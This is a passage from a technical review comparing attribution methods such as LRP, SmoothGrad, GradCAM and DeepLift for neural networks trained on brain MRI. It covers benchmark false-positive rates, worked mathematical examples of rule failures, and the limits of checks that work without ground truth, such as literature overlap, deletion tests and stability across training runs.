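Object outlines are a weak ground truth for photographs, because a network may recognise a boat partly by the water around it. A method that traced conspicuous outlines would also score well on photographs, where objects usually have them, and badly on the putamen, which doesn't. This could explain both LRP's success on photographs and its failure on brain scans. The reversal is good evidence that a method's performance on photographs doesn't predict how it will perform on brain scans, but it can't establish why. A fairer comparison would process both sets of maps in the same way and use a photographic task in which the researchers had constructed the informative region.

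### Contrast and the first layer

Siegel and colleagues blame particular sets of LRP rules, not the LRP framework. The basic rule is equivalent to Input × Gradient, which did well, so passing relevance back through the layers can work on brain scans. They tested combinations of rules because these are usually recommended, and they discussed the implementation with Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, two of LRP's developers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes such combinations as more faithful in practice than any single rule. But Siegel and colleagues say the quantitative support for these combinations comes from photographs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* calls the choice of rule for each layer a design decision that researchers should justify.

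LRP's false positives may occur because alpha2-beta1 and z-plus draw relevance towards high-contrast borders, such as those between fluid and tissue. This would fit LRP's good results on the ventricles and the watermark experiment, in which LRP marked a conspicuous logo whether or not it was a clue. However, the ventricles and the brain stem were the only targets in the high-contrast group, and they were also unusually large. Lesions fit the explanation less well. They stand out brightly on FLAIR, so a method that follows contrast should find them easily, yet SmoothGrad found them better than LRP did.

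Another possibility is that voxels with extreme brightness amplify the relevance they receive. Applying the flat rule in the first layer partly tests this, because the rule ignores both brightness and weights. It lowered the false positive rate in all eight regions, from an average of 0.54 to 0.36 with alpha2-beta1 and from 0.56 to 0.42 with z-plus. Extreme voxel values may therefore be part of the problem. But the flat rule also spreads relevance over neighbouring voxels, which lowers isolated peaks, and a single peak is enough to make a map a false positive. The remaining false positives must also have some cause in the later layers.

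### Losing what the network subtracts

Alpha2-beta1 and z-plus also distort or discard inhibitory signals. This matters whenever a network isolates a region by subtracting its surroundings. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of the target region and $x_2$ that of its neighbour. One filter covers both, another covers only the neighbour, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second result from the first:

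$$h_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad h_2=x_2,\qquad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)=x_1$$

With $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, the output is 3. Changing the neighbour's brightness does not affect it, so a correct map should assign the neighbour zero attribution.

| Method | Target | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 | 0 |
| Input × Gradient, LRP-0, DeepLift with a baseline of zeros | 3 | 0 |
| Z-plus | 2.25 | 0.75 |
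| Alpha2-beta1 | 9 | −3 |

Z-plus ignores the subtraction, so all the relevance goes to $h_1$, which passes a quarter of it to the neighbour. Alpha2-beta1 includes the subtraction but gives it too much weight. Once the signs are removed, both methods put a quarter of the relevance in the wrong place. The methods that are correct here are also the ones that did well in the benchmark. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions the general problem that some LRP rules can assign relevance to an input with no influence on the output.

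The example may also explain why the two families of rules had such similar false positive rates. If the only problem were that z-plus drops inhibitory signals, alpha2-beta1 should have had a much lower rate, because it keeps them in some form.

A rule that Siegel and colleagues didn't include, called gamma, would allow a cleaner test. It multiplies positive contributions by $1+\gamma$ and leaves negative ones as they are, so it changes gradually from the basic rule at $\gamma=0$ to z-plus at very large values. In the example, the neighbour receives

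$$R_2=\frac{3\gamma}{3+4\gamma}$$

which is 0 for $\gamma=0$, about 0.43 for $\gamma=1$, and close to 0.75 when $\gamma$ is very large. If lost inhibition is the main cause of LRP's errors on brain scans, the false positive rate should rise in much the same way as $\gamma$ increases. Siegel and colleagues moved their own analysis of LRP's settings to a separate manuscript, so their main comparison leaves open which cause matters most.

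### Rules that ignore the later layers

A more fundamental problem is that some rules hardly take the network's last layers into account. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved this for z-plus under fairly general conditions. With z-plus, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below it in shares that are never negative. For a layer with two neurons, the shares might be

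$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The left column shows how the first upper neuron divides its relevance, and the right column shows how the second one does. Passing relevance through five such layers multiplies the matrix by itself:

$$Z^5\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.572&0.570\\0.428&0.430\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns are now almost identical. About 57% of the relevance reaches the first input, whether it all starts at the first neuron or the second. The map therefore barely depends on the decision made in the upper layers. The basic rule doesn't have this problem because it allows negative shares, which can keep the columns different.

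Sixt and colleagues applied z-plus to VGG-16, an older network for classifying photographs, to explain its scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture, and the two maps were nearly identical. They also sent random relevance back from different layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and measured how similar the results became. Alpha2-beta1, Excitation Backprop and Guided Backpropagation also converged. DeepLift was the only modified rule that did not converge, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. These findings agree well with the brain benchmark, in which DeepLift and Input × Gradient succeeded and the standard LRP combinations failed.

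The convergence is slower in convolutional networks. A filter that covers a single position mixes only the channels there, so the map can still show where the relevance was but not which pattern it belonged to. Overlapping filters also mix neighbouring positions.

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, dispute part of the evidence. A common check replaces a network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and rejects a method if its maps hardly change. They prove that random noise scores almost perfectly on this check, so it favours speckled gradient maps. They also point out that a network can't respond to a feature its intact lower layers have discarded, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In a ResNet, the shortcuts carry information around the randomised layer, and the network's outputs before and after randomisation are still correlated.

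These are good reasons not to rank methods by this check. But they don't refute the proof for z-plus, and Sixt and colleagues randomised the relevance instead of the weights, which left the network unchanged.

For brain scans, the convergence can't be complete. If LRP marked the ventricles and the brain stem regardless of the target, nearly every map for the gyrus rectus would be a false positive, because large parts of both structures lie more than two centimetres from it. The actual false-positive rates were 0.08 to 0.22, so the maps must depend on the target to some extent, perhaps because training also changes the early layers. Sending random relevance back through the benchmark's own networks would show how much information from the later layers survives.

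### Could the extra relevance be faithful?

LRP might also be correctly marking distant regions, if the networks use them as suppressors to adjust for general shrinkage. SmoothGrad might then have scored well only because it missed them.

The results from the other methods make this unlikely to be the main explanation. Gradients are sensitive to suppressors, as the example with head size showed. If the brain networks had relied heavily on the ventricles as a suppressor, SmoothGrad, Input × Gradient and DeepLift should all have highlighted them. Z-plus drops an input wherever it inhibits a neuron, yet it had a higher false positive rate than alpha2-beta1 in most regions.

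It is harder to rule out that the network gathers context from the whole brain, because the scoring removes most of the faint relevance that the gradient maps of such a network would show. LRP may turn some of this relevance into visible peaks, but they would exaggerate the importance of particular places.

### Why GradCAM misses

Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for GradCAM's poor results. First, GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, which suits objects that a network assembles from edges and parts, but a white matter lesion is just a group of bright voxels that early layers can already detect. Second, the last layer's grid is too coarse for small structures.

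The coarse grid may explain why GradCAM found the pallidum but not the adjacent putamen, since a small shift in a wide blob changes which neighbour ranks highest. But using the finer grid of an earlier layer improved results in some regions and worsened them in others. This is understandable, because ResNet-50 averages each channel just before its output, so GradCAM's single weight per channel is correct only for the last layer. In earlier layers, a filter may respond to the same kind of edge in many places, and GradCAM marks them all even if only one matters for the target.

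Even in the last layer, a cell's position may not match the brain region it carries information about. Each cell receives input from a large part of the scan, so the network can store information about the putamen in a cell located elsewhere. The maps would then be wrong in the same way for everyone, which fits the hit rates of zero.

GradCAM's handling of negative values is another possible explanation. It sets negative totals to zero, so a region disappears from the map if the network represents it mainly through channels that lower the prediction. Repeating the benchmark without this last step would be a simple test.

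### Networks of a different design

Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them. Nishankar and colleagues compared attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformers, using 1,000 photographs. They ranked the methods for each network by the pointing game and calculated how well the rankings agreed. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 is the average expected from random rankings. The correlation between the rankings for the ResNet and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified form of attention, was only 0.17.

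GradCAM's share of relevance inside the object fell from 58% on the ResNet to 27% on EfficientViT-B2, not far above the 18% expected by chance. Every position in EfficientViT-B2's final grid draws on the whole image, and Nishankar and colleagues think this lets the map's peak drift away from the object. SmoothGrad was never the best method by this measure, but it stayed between 37% and 46% on all eight networks. The networks differ in size, so design may not be the only cause of the differences between them.

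Standard LRP software would not run on any of the transformers. A version called AttnLRP has suitable rules for just one of the seven, the original vision transformer. Anyone who wants to use LRP on a newer design must first work out rules for it.

How well each method ranks also depends on the network for medical images. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ranked eleven methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images, none of the brain. They averaged each method's rank over six measures, such as how fast the network's confidence returns as the most relevant pixels are restored. On a ResNet-50, GradCAM's average rank worsened from 2.67 on ImageNet to 7.78 on CT scans, consistent with Siegel and colleagues' explanation. On a vision transformer, however, GradCAM ranked first for both CT scans and photographs, and SmoothGrad ranked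 last overall. On CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and captions, occlusion ranked first.

None of these measures uses a known region, so their rankings aren't directly comparable with those for brain scans. The rankings are still a good reason not to assume SmoothGrad would rank first on a transformer trained on 3D MRI. Siegel and colleagues left transformers to later work, and the University of Tübingen project plans to run the same kind of benchmark on several network designs.

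## Judging maps of real disease and ageing without ground truth

Researchers studying Alzheimer's disease or ageing can't construct the prediction target. The data supply a diagnosis or an age, and the map is often meant to show which regions matter. Researchers therefore check such maps indirectly, by comparing them with earlier findings or other maps, altering the scan or the network, or retraining the network. These checks test different standards of correctness, so a map can do well on one and badly on another.

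### Seventeen markers of ageing

The last stage of Siegel and colleagues' benchmark is a check of this kind. They trained networks to predict age from the T1 scans of 27,513 healthy people and computed maps for another 1,172. For each person, they ranked the 101 atlas regions by relevance, as they did for the hit rate. They then counted how many of the top 17 were among the 17 regions that change with age according to a 2011 analysis by Walhovd and colleagues. They averaged the result over three training runs. SmoothGrad's maps overlapped strongly with this list, which Siegel and colleagues see as support for the maps being biologically plausible.

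If a method ranked the regions at random, the expected number of markers in the top 17 would be

$$17\times\frac{17}{101}\approx 2.9$$

or 17% of the list. An overlap well above that looks impressive, but the markers are very broad. They include the whole cerebral cortex, all the cerebral white matter, the cerebellum, the brain stem and the ventricles, as well as smaller structures such as the hippocampus and the caudate. Together they cover almost the entire brain, so nearly every voxel that a map could mark lies in one of them.

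A map can still score badly, because some of the 101 regions lie inside others. The Destrieux atlas divides the cortex of each hemisphere into 74 folds and grooves, which leaves 27 other regions, and all 17 markers seem to be among those 27. The cerebral cortex as a whole therefore counts as a marker, but its individual folds don't. A map with 17 thinning folds at the top would score zero. If a method always ranked the folds last and ordered the other 27 regions at random, it would be expected to find

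$$17\times\frac{17}{27}\approx 10.7$$

markers, or 63% of the list, without any information about ageing.

Five of the markers are fluid-filled spaces. A method that traced the border between fluid and tissue could find all five in any brain, which would give it an overlap of 29%. Scoring a random map and an edge filter the same way would show how much of a method's result comes from the choice of markers. Siegel and colleagues also used the overlap, along with RMA, to choose the 99th-percentile cut, so the score is not fully independent of how they processed the maps. They acknowledge that the comparison is a plausibility check, not absolute ground truth.

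### A discovery lowers the score

Agreement with the literature is a poor test for a map that is supposed to reveal something new, because it counts new findings as errors. Suppose a network relies on 17 regions, of which 12 are known markers of ageing and five are new. A map that correctly shows all 17 would match the literature on 12 of them, or 71%. A map that replaces the five new regions with other known markers would score 100%, even though the network doesn't use those five markers.

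A faithful map can also miss known markers because the network may not rely on them. Walhovd and colleagues studied differences in volume, but a network can also use tissue brightness. And if a few regions are enough to estimate age, the network doesn't need the rest.

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2023) found that heatmaps for Alzheimer's disease captured the patterns reported in a large meta-analysis of imaging studies. Siegel and colleagues cite this study both as support for gradient-based methods and for the estimate that up to half of a model's explanations in realistic settings may reflect spurious associations. Overlap with a meta-analysis can't establish either claim by itself. Relevance outside the published pattern may come from a scanner artefact, an error in the method or a real effect that earlier studies missed, and a method that follows anatomy may place relevance inside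 the pattern.

Comparing maps with another analysis of the same people's scans depends less on earlier findings. In *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*, Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026) predicted six kinds of brain pathology, including amyloid, tau and Lewy bodies, from MRI and other data. They compared maps from occlusion, GradCAM and Integrated Gradients with voxel-based morphometry, a standard technique that tests at each voxel whether the amount of tissue differs between groups. Autopsies had confirmed the diagnoses, which makes the labels unusually trustworthy, but an autopsy doesn't show which part of the scan a network used.

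Voxel-based morphometry comes close to the statistical association property, because it identifies voxels that are individually related to the disease. If a map agrees with it, the marked tissue probably differs between patients and controls. But a map that correctly marks a suppressor variable, or marks regions that are informative only in combination, will disagree with it.

A relevance map can highlight the right place without showing what the network detected there. To address this problem for brain age, *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (2025), by Hofmann and colleagues, relates each participant's relevance map to interpretable structural features of the ageing brain. For example, relevance beside a ventricle could reflect the width of the ventricle or damaged white matter next to it, and such associations can suggest which is more likely. The associations are weaker evidence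 that the network uses the feature. Clark and colleagues' watermarks raised the relevance of their area even when they had not been a clue in training, so a visible lesion might also attract relevance even if it does not affect the predicted age.

Some studies build the anatomical comparison into a larger system. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (2025) used scans of 3,253 people from six cohorts and treated measurements of brain structure as a substitute for ground truth. Groups of similar explanations became more coherent when the researchers added structural measurements to the relevance maps. We would expect some improvement if similar measurements were used both to enrich the maps and to evaluate the result. Six clinicians also assessed the explanations and saw opportunities and problems for clinical use.

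Expert approval can also mislead. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes a brain-imaging study in which three networks had similar accuracy but gave quite different explanations for the same images. Clinicians tended to read the explanations as confirmation even when they were unstable.

Plausibility checks are most useful for catching gross failures. If an accurate network's map lies mostly outside the head, either the network has learned an artefact or the attribution method is wrong.

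### When several methods agree

Without ground truth, researchers often look for regions that several methods mark. *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (2024), a review of graph neural network studies, suggests that a biomarker could count as more robust if it appears with methods based on different approaches. Only 6 of the 65 studies it covers used objective measures of robustness.

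Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply this idea systematically in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*. They trained networks of two designs, a ResNet and a vision transformer, to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition, using scans of 2,754 people for training and another 306 for testing. To use networks already trained on photographs, they worked with single slices from the middle of the brain in three orientations. They applied eleven attribution methods, nine of which ran on both designs.

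If attribution maps agree across both methods and networks, the features they mark are more credible. If the maps differ only between methods, the methods are probably measuring different things. If they differ only between networks, the networks have probably learned different features.

Several gradient-based methods produced similar maps, with high relevance in the hippocampus, the ventricles and the cingulate gyrus. Martin and colleagues think this agreement adds validity, but they also note that the methods all rely on the network's weights and differ mainly in how they include the input. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation. In the two-voxel network, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave identical values, so a second map would have added no new evidence.

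For agreement between the two network designs, Martin and colleagues used the Dice coefficient on the top 10% of pixels in the average map for people classified as having Alzheimer's:

$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2|X\cap Y|}{|X|+|Y|}$$

Two random selections of 10% of a slice's pixels would on average share 1% of the slice's pixels, giving a Dice coefficient of about 0.1. If both selections stayed within a brain that filled half the slice, the coefficient would be about 0.2. On slices that run from ear to ear, plain backpropagation reached 0.64, and LIME, which hides random parts of an image and fits a simple model to the network's responses, reached 0.67. On slices that separate left from right, the maps hardly overlapped, whichever method was used.

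Differences between the networks, rather than a failure of the methods, could explain the lack of overlap. A slice exactly between the two hemispheres misses the hippocampus, so the networks had to use other signs of the disease and may have used different ones. The high overlap on the other slices is more encouraging because the two networks have very different designs. But both learned from the same people, so both could have learned the same artefact if the data contained one.

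Martin and colleagues also tested whether relevance is useful for prognosis. They predicted which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia, using age, sex, education, a genetic risk factor and a cognitive test. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher if a model ranks the people who will develop dementia above the others. Adding the average relevance of each person's map raised the score from 62.8% to 69.4%. When the model already included the network's estimated probability of Alzheimer's disease, adding relevance raised the score only from 84.4% to 86.1%.

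The smaller gain is more informative, because relevance may simply be higher in people whom the network considers ill. But that gain is about as large as the standard deviation over 25 repetitions, and it comes from a test set of 56 people and the best of many combinations. Averaging over the whole map also discards all information about location, so even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the map marked the right places.

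### Seven networks for schizophrenia

In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) trained seven 3D convolutional networks on scans of 101 patients with schizophrenia and 91 controls, and applied the same attribution method to each network. Every network had an average accuracy above 70%, with no significant difference between them. The researchers expected networks that had learned real signs of the disorder to agree on the regions involved.

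The GradCAM maps differed greatly. Four networks failed the first criterion, which allowed at most half of the relevance to lie outside the brain. Jelitzki and colleagues suspect that implausible maps indicate that a network has memorised its data set. This is possible with so few scans, but Siegel and colleagues' results suggest that GradCAM may instead have misplaced the relevance, since it often marked the wrong place even when the signal was known to be in one region. Retraining the four networks on scans with everything outside the brain removed would help to decide between these explanations. If their accuracy stayed the same, the background was not necessary for it.

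Jelitzki and colleagues also dropped a fifth network because its centre of relevance did not clearly differ between patients and controls. They then compared the two groups' maps for each of the remaining networks, BrainID and ResNet18, and found a large cluster of differences in both. The significance of these clusters is hard to judge because a difference between the groups was one of the conditions for keeping a network.

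The 1% of voxels with the strongest differences did not overlap between the two networks. Jelitzki and colleagues therefore relaxed the threshold and intersected the entire clusters, which are much larger. BrainID's cluster contains 100,743 voxels, about 5% of its input volume. The strongest part of the intersection lay mainly in the right frontal lobe. Jelitzki and colleagues consider this location plausible because earlier studies of schizophrenia had reported changes in frontal, temporal and deep structures. Those areas make up so much of the brain that a coarse map would probably match some of them by chance.

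### Deleting the marked voxels

Unlike the checks so far, a deletion test compares the map with the network's behaviour. It removes the voxels with the highest relevance in the map, runs the network again, removes the next group, and so on. If the map is faithful, the network's confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most relevant voxels first, so confidence should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

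Neither test requires knowing which region is biologically right, so a map that highlights a scanner artefact can pass, and it should if the network relies on the artefact. But the choice of values that replace the removed voxels matters as much here as it does for occlusion, because an unnatural image may lower the network's confidence whichever voxels are removed.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured this effect on breast MRI in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Their transformer classifies a breast as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They evaluated the maps on 116 test scans by deleting small patches in steps of 5% and calculating the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. They deleted the patches in four ways. Three replaced them with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. Black and white were far outside the range of brightness in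 the test scans. The fourth, attention masking, changes no brightness values but prevents the transformer from using the selected patches.

| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
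| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Deleting patches in random order did about as well as following any of the maps when the deleted patches were replaced with black, but every map clearly outperformed random order when attention masking was used instead. The same maps and the same network could therefore lead to the conclusion that attribution is useless or that it works, depending on how the patches were deleted.

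Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that the ranking changes with the protocol. GradCAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, are the best two methods in every column. They swap places between fillings and when only the first 30% of deletions count, but their differences are smaller than the uncertainty. The loss of contrast with the random order is a more serious problem than these changes in ranking.

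The comparison also depends on whether a map explains a particular class. Some attention-based methods produce one map for all classes, while GradCAM explains the score of one chosen class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged GradCAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. A benchmark that compares the two kinds of map therefore partly measures this difference. Networks that predict only an age or a volume don't have this problem, because they have a single output.

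Attention masking isn't available for the convolutional networks that most brain studies use. One alternative is to train a new network on scans with the marked voxels removed, as in Siegel and colleagues' masking test. Poolpol and colleagues mention that several methods did little better than a random ranking when other researchers tested them this way. In brain scans, however, retraining can make a correct map look wrong. If the original network relied on the hippocampus and the map marked it, the new network can use the ventricles instead and predict almost as well. The new network can also get information from the holes themselves. If a map outlines each person's ventricles, for example, the size of the hole shows how large they were.

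Even deletion and insertion can disagree with each other. *EvalAttAI* (2023) found that the two tests gave contradictory results on small photographs, so it proposed a different measure. A good score on such a test also doesn't imply that a map matches what a clinician expects. In Poolpol and colleagues' example of a malignant case, all the class-specific maps marked the lesion, but the methods' deletion scores differed widely. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) therefore considered both faithfulness and agreement with other evidence when they benchmarked explanation methods for networks that infer mental states from functional MRI. A network may need only one of the many regions involved in a mental state, so its most faithful map can agree poorly with other evidence about that state.

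### Randomising the weights or the labels

The weight-randomisation check randomises the network's weights instead of altering the scan, and a method fails if its maps hardly change. *Interpretable machine learning for dementia*, a systematic review, notes that several methods failed sanity checks of this kind in computer vision. *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* later applied the check to medical images, as one of a set of tests for networks that detect brain tumours.

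An edge filter fails this check because it doesn't use the weights. But passing is only weak evidence that a map marks the features those weights detect, because random noise also passes.

A related check keeps the training procedure but shuffles the labels. For brain age, a researcher could assign every person's age to someone else, train a second network and compare the maps. The new network can't learn how ageing changes the brain, so if a method still produced the familiar pattern around the ventricles, the pattern would probably come from the scans. However, a network can memorise individual people, and the shape of the ventricles may help it do so, so some relevance there could still be faithful.

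### Stability across training runs

Researchers can also check whether repeating the work produces the same map, but according to Munroe and colleagues, 62 of 75 studies of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging did not evaluate robustness. The others varied the training data, scan processing or network settings. Removing the skull from the images, for example, often changed the explanations.

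*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance*, published in *Medical Image Analysis* in June 2026, makes the strongest case for stability. It compares seven measures of explanation quality across eight attribution methods, two prediction tasks and several network designs, using scans from UK Biobank and ADNI, the large American study of Alzheimer's disease. A robustness score performs best. It measures how similar a method's maps are when the same network is trained from different random starts.

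The researchers compared the measures at three levels. First, they checked whether each measure agrees with clinical evidence, namely voxel-based morphometry, associations with regional volumes, and radiologists' judgements. Many widely used measures had almost no correlation with this evidence. Second, the researchers examined whether each measure reflects the attribution method or mainly the network's design, which often had a strong influence. Third, they assessed the measures' computing time and stability. Only the robustness score did well at all three levels, and the researchers recommend it as a proxy for clinical validity.

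This is useful evidence that stable maps tend to look right to radiologists and agree with known anatomy, but it isn't direct evidence that they are faithful. All three clinical standards at the first level concern the brain and the disease, not the network. If a network relied on an artefact, a good measure of faithfulness would favour maps of the artefact. It would then correlate poorly with morphometry and be wrongly judged a bad measure.

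The second level has a similar ambiguity. A measure that gives the same result for every network design makes methods easier to rank. But some methods may really work worse on some designs, as GradCAM did on one of the transformers in Nishankar and colleagues' comparison, and the measure's results should then differ between designs.

The robustness score is also quick to compute only if the networks are already trained. Each of the 18-layer networks that Siegel and colleagues used to check their corrected IDPs took about two days to train on a powerful graphics processor, so training from five random starts would take about ten days of computing for each prediction target.

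Another stability test adds noise to the scan and leaves the network unchanged. *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a review, describes an experiment in which Douglas and Farahani added slight noise typical of MRI, which did not greatly change the network's predictions. LRP's maps changed less than LIME's. Yet LRP's usual rules produced many false positives in Siegel and colleagues' benchmark, so a map that changes little under noise may still be wrong.

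### How a stable map can be wrong

An edge filter gives exactly the same map after every training run, because it doesn't use the network. Its robustness score would be perfect. Real attribution methods depend on the network to some extent, but the same problem can occur in a weaker form. Suppose the map from training run $r$ is the sum of three uncorrelated parts:

$$R^{(r)}=C+L+U^{(r)}$$

Here $C$ is an artefact that depends only on the scan, such as relevance along edges, $L$ reflects features that the network learns in every run, and $U^{(r)}$ reflects features that it learns only in that run. The correlation between the maps from two runs is

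$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)+\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)+\mathrm{Var}(L)+\mathrm{Var}(U)}$$

For a perfectly faithful method, $C$ is zero, so its maps have a correlation of 0.5 if $L$ and $U$ have the same variance. If a second method adds an edge artefact with twice that variance, the artefact makes the method less faithful but raises the correlation to $3/4=0.75$, so it looks more robust.

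Such an artefact could also agree with clinical evidence. Alzheimer's disease enlarges the ventricles, so morphometry finds differences along their walls, where an edge filter responds strongly. A method that favours those edges would score well on both stability and agreement with morphometry, and the two scores would be correlated even though neither reflected the network.

The multiple sclerosis maps are a real example of stable error. Siegel and colleagues trained a second network, and both of the opposite patterns appeared again. If the two patterns can't both be correct, at least one group of methods was wrong in the same way both times.

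An unstable map may still be correct, because two networks can reach the same accuracy with different features, and faithful maps of those networks should differ. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) warns against confusing the weaknesses of an attribution method with those of the trained model, and proposes a measure intended to separate them.

Instability is a clearer sign of trouble if it comes from noise in the method. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that interpret electrocardiograms, compared maps across networks trained from different random starts. The average correlation between maps was 0.82 for SmoothGrad and 0.29 for Guided GradCAM. The study applied both methods to the same networks, so differences in what the networks had learned can't explain the gap. SmoothGrad's higher correlation is consistent with its success on brain scans. However, SmoothGrad averages over noisy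 copies of the input to remove random variation, which would help it on a stability test in any case.

Correlations between brain maps also need a baseline. Suppose two maps contain independent random noise inside the brain, converted to absolute values, and zeros everywhere else. If the brain fills 1,500 of the scan's 7,200 cubic centimetres, the correlation over the whole scan is about 0.58, because both maps have higher values inside the brain than outside it. The correlation is zero when calculated only inside the brain. One study in Munroe and colleagues' review reported a correlation of 0.59 between maps from two data sets, but that figure means little unless the calculation left out the background.

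A better baseline compares maps of the same scan from networks trained on different tasks. If the maps for age and sex are as similar as the maps from two networks trained on age, the stability comes largely from the scan or from features that both tasks share. The corrected IDPs allow a stricter test of the robustness score, because every network trained on the hippocampal target has to use the hippocampus. Researchers could measure each method's stability on these networks and check whether the more stable methods also have fewer false positives. *Beyond Accuracy*, Chakroborty's (2026) thesis on 3D networks for Alzheimer's disease, concludes that no single measure is sufficient and that common validation procedures can be misleading about faithfulness.

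## Explanation quality and predictive performance

Accuracy describes a network's predictions, whereas explanation performance describes how well its attribution maps match a known region. The two could rise together, because a network that has learned the task probably depends on the region that defines it. But an attribution method can also highlight regions that an accurate network does not rely on, or correctly show what an inaccurate network uses. Most studies of real disease report accuracy before they show maps, so a reader may take high accuracy as a reason to trust the maps as well as the predictions.

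### Round and irregular lesions

The main controlled study of this relationship, *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), uses two-dimensional images. It compares networks with different kinds of pre-training. In pre-training, a network first learns another task with plenty of data, and researchers then retrain some or all of its layers on the task they care about. This is common in medical imaging because labelled scans are scarce.

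They took slices from the T1 scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to every slice. The lesions in a slice were either all round or all irregular, and the network had to tell which. To sort the shapes, they compared each lesion's area $A$ with its perimeter $p$:

$$\text{compactness}=\frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

A circle has a compactness of 1, and a square has one just under 0.8. Round lesions had to exceed 0.8, and irregular ones had to stay below 0.4. Both classes contain bright lesions, so brightness alone doesn't identify the class. As controls, Oliveira and colleagues also scored two edge filters and an untrained network.

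Oliveira and colleagues started with two versions of the VGG-16 network, one trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet and the other to tell men's brains from women's on MRI slices without lesions. They then retrained each version on the lesion task to five depths, from the first block of convolutional layers alone to the whole network. They trained each combination of version and depth 15 times and kept the most accurate networks (three according to one passage of the paper, five according to another).

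They computed maps with seven methods, including LRP, DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, and scored the maps by rank accuracy, with the lesions as the mask. They used only the 2,371 test images that every trained network had classified correctly, so misclassifications can't explain the low scores.

All the networks were more than 90% accurate except those with only one retrained block. Networks pre-trained on photographs were consistently more accurate than those pre-trained on MRI, but in some settings their maps were considerably worse. This was clearest with Deconvolution and, to some extent, Guided Backpropagation, but it happened with every method when only one or two blocks had been retrained. A developer who picked the most accurate network could therefore end up with the worse maps.

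Overall, though, more accurate networks had better maps. Oliveira and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient in the main text. Because this correlation could distort the comparison between the two kinds of pre-training, they repeated the analysis with five networks of similar accuracy for each combination of pre-training and network depth. In this analysis, the networks pre-trained on MRI had better maps with every attribution method. Their maps also stayed good over a wider range of accuracy, while the maps from networks pre-trained on photographs quickly got worse as accuracy fell.

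The networks pre-trained on photographs were usually more accurate than those pre-trained on MRI, so matching by accuracy probably selected either unusually poor networks from the first group or unusually good ones from the second. A training run that went badly may have produced a network with other faults too, so the matched comparison could exaggerate the benefit of MRI pre-training.

### Why accuracy and map quality might rise together

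The correlation could arise even if attribution methods work equally well on more and less accurate networks. All the lesions in a slice have the same type, so here too a network can classify the slice after detecting just one. If a slice has four lesions of equal size and the network uses one of them, a faithful map may score as low as 0.25. A network that uses all four can make up for a mistake about one of them, so it should be more accurate, and a faithful map of it could score 1. Oliveira and colleagues did notice that most maps left out some of the lesions.

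They have a different explanation for the poor maps after pre-training on photographs. The network may still contain representations of things like cats and dogs, which could interfere when a method passes relevance back through the layers. They also think their results challenge the popular view that a network's first layers transfer well from one kind of image to another. But as they describe the procedure, retraining started with the layers nearest the image, so those layers could change in every version. The frozen later layers seem a more likely source of the problem.

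Even for accurate networks and correctly classified images, individual maps ranged from very good to very poor. This matters to a doctor, who has to interpret one map rather than an average. The experiment is also limited as evidence about brain scans in general, because it used a single network design and the difference between round and irregular lesions has no medical meaning.

### Eight regions in three dimensions

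Siegel and colleagues used 3D prediction targets that differed greatly in difficulty, though varying accuracy was not their aim. The table lists eight corrected IDPs from easiest to hardest, with the share of each one's maps that had strong relevance far from the target.

| Measurement | $R^2$ | False positive rate, LRP (alpha2-beta1) | False positive rate, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caudate, volume | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
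| Pallidum, brightness | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
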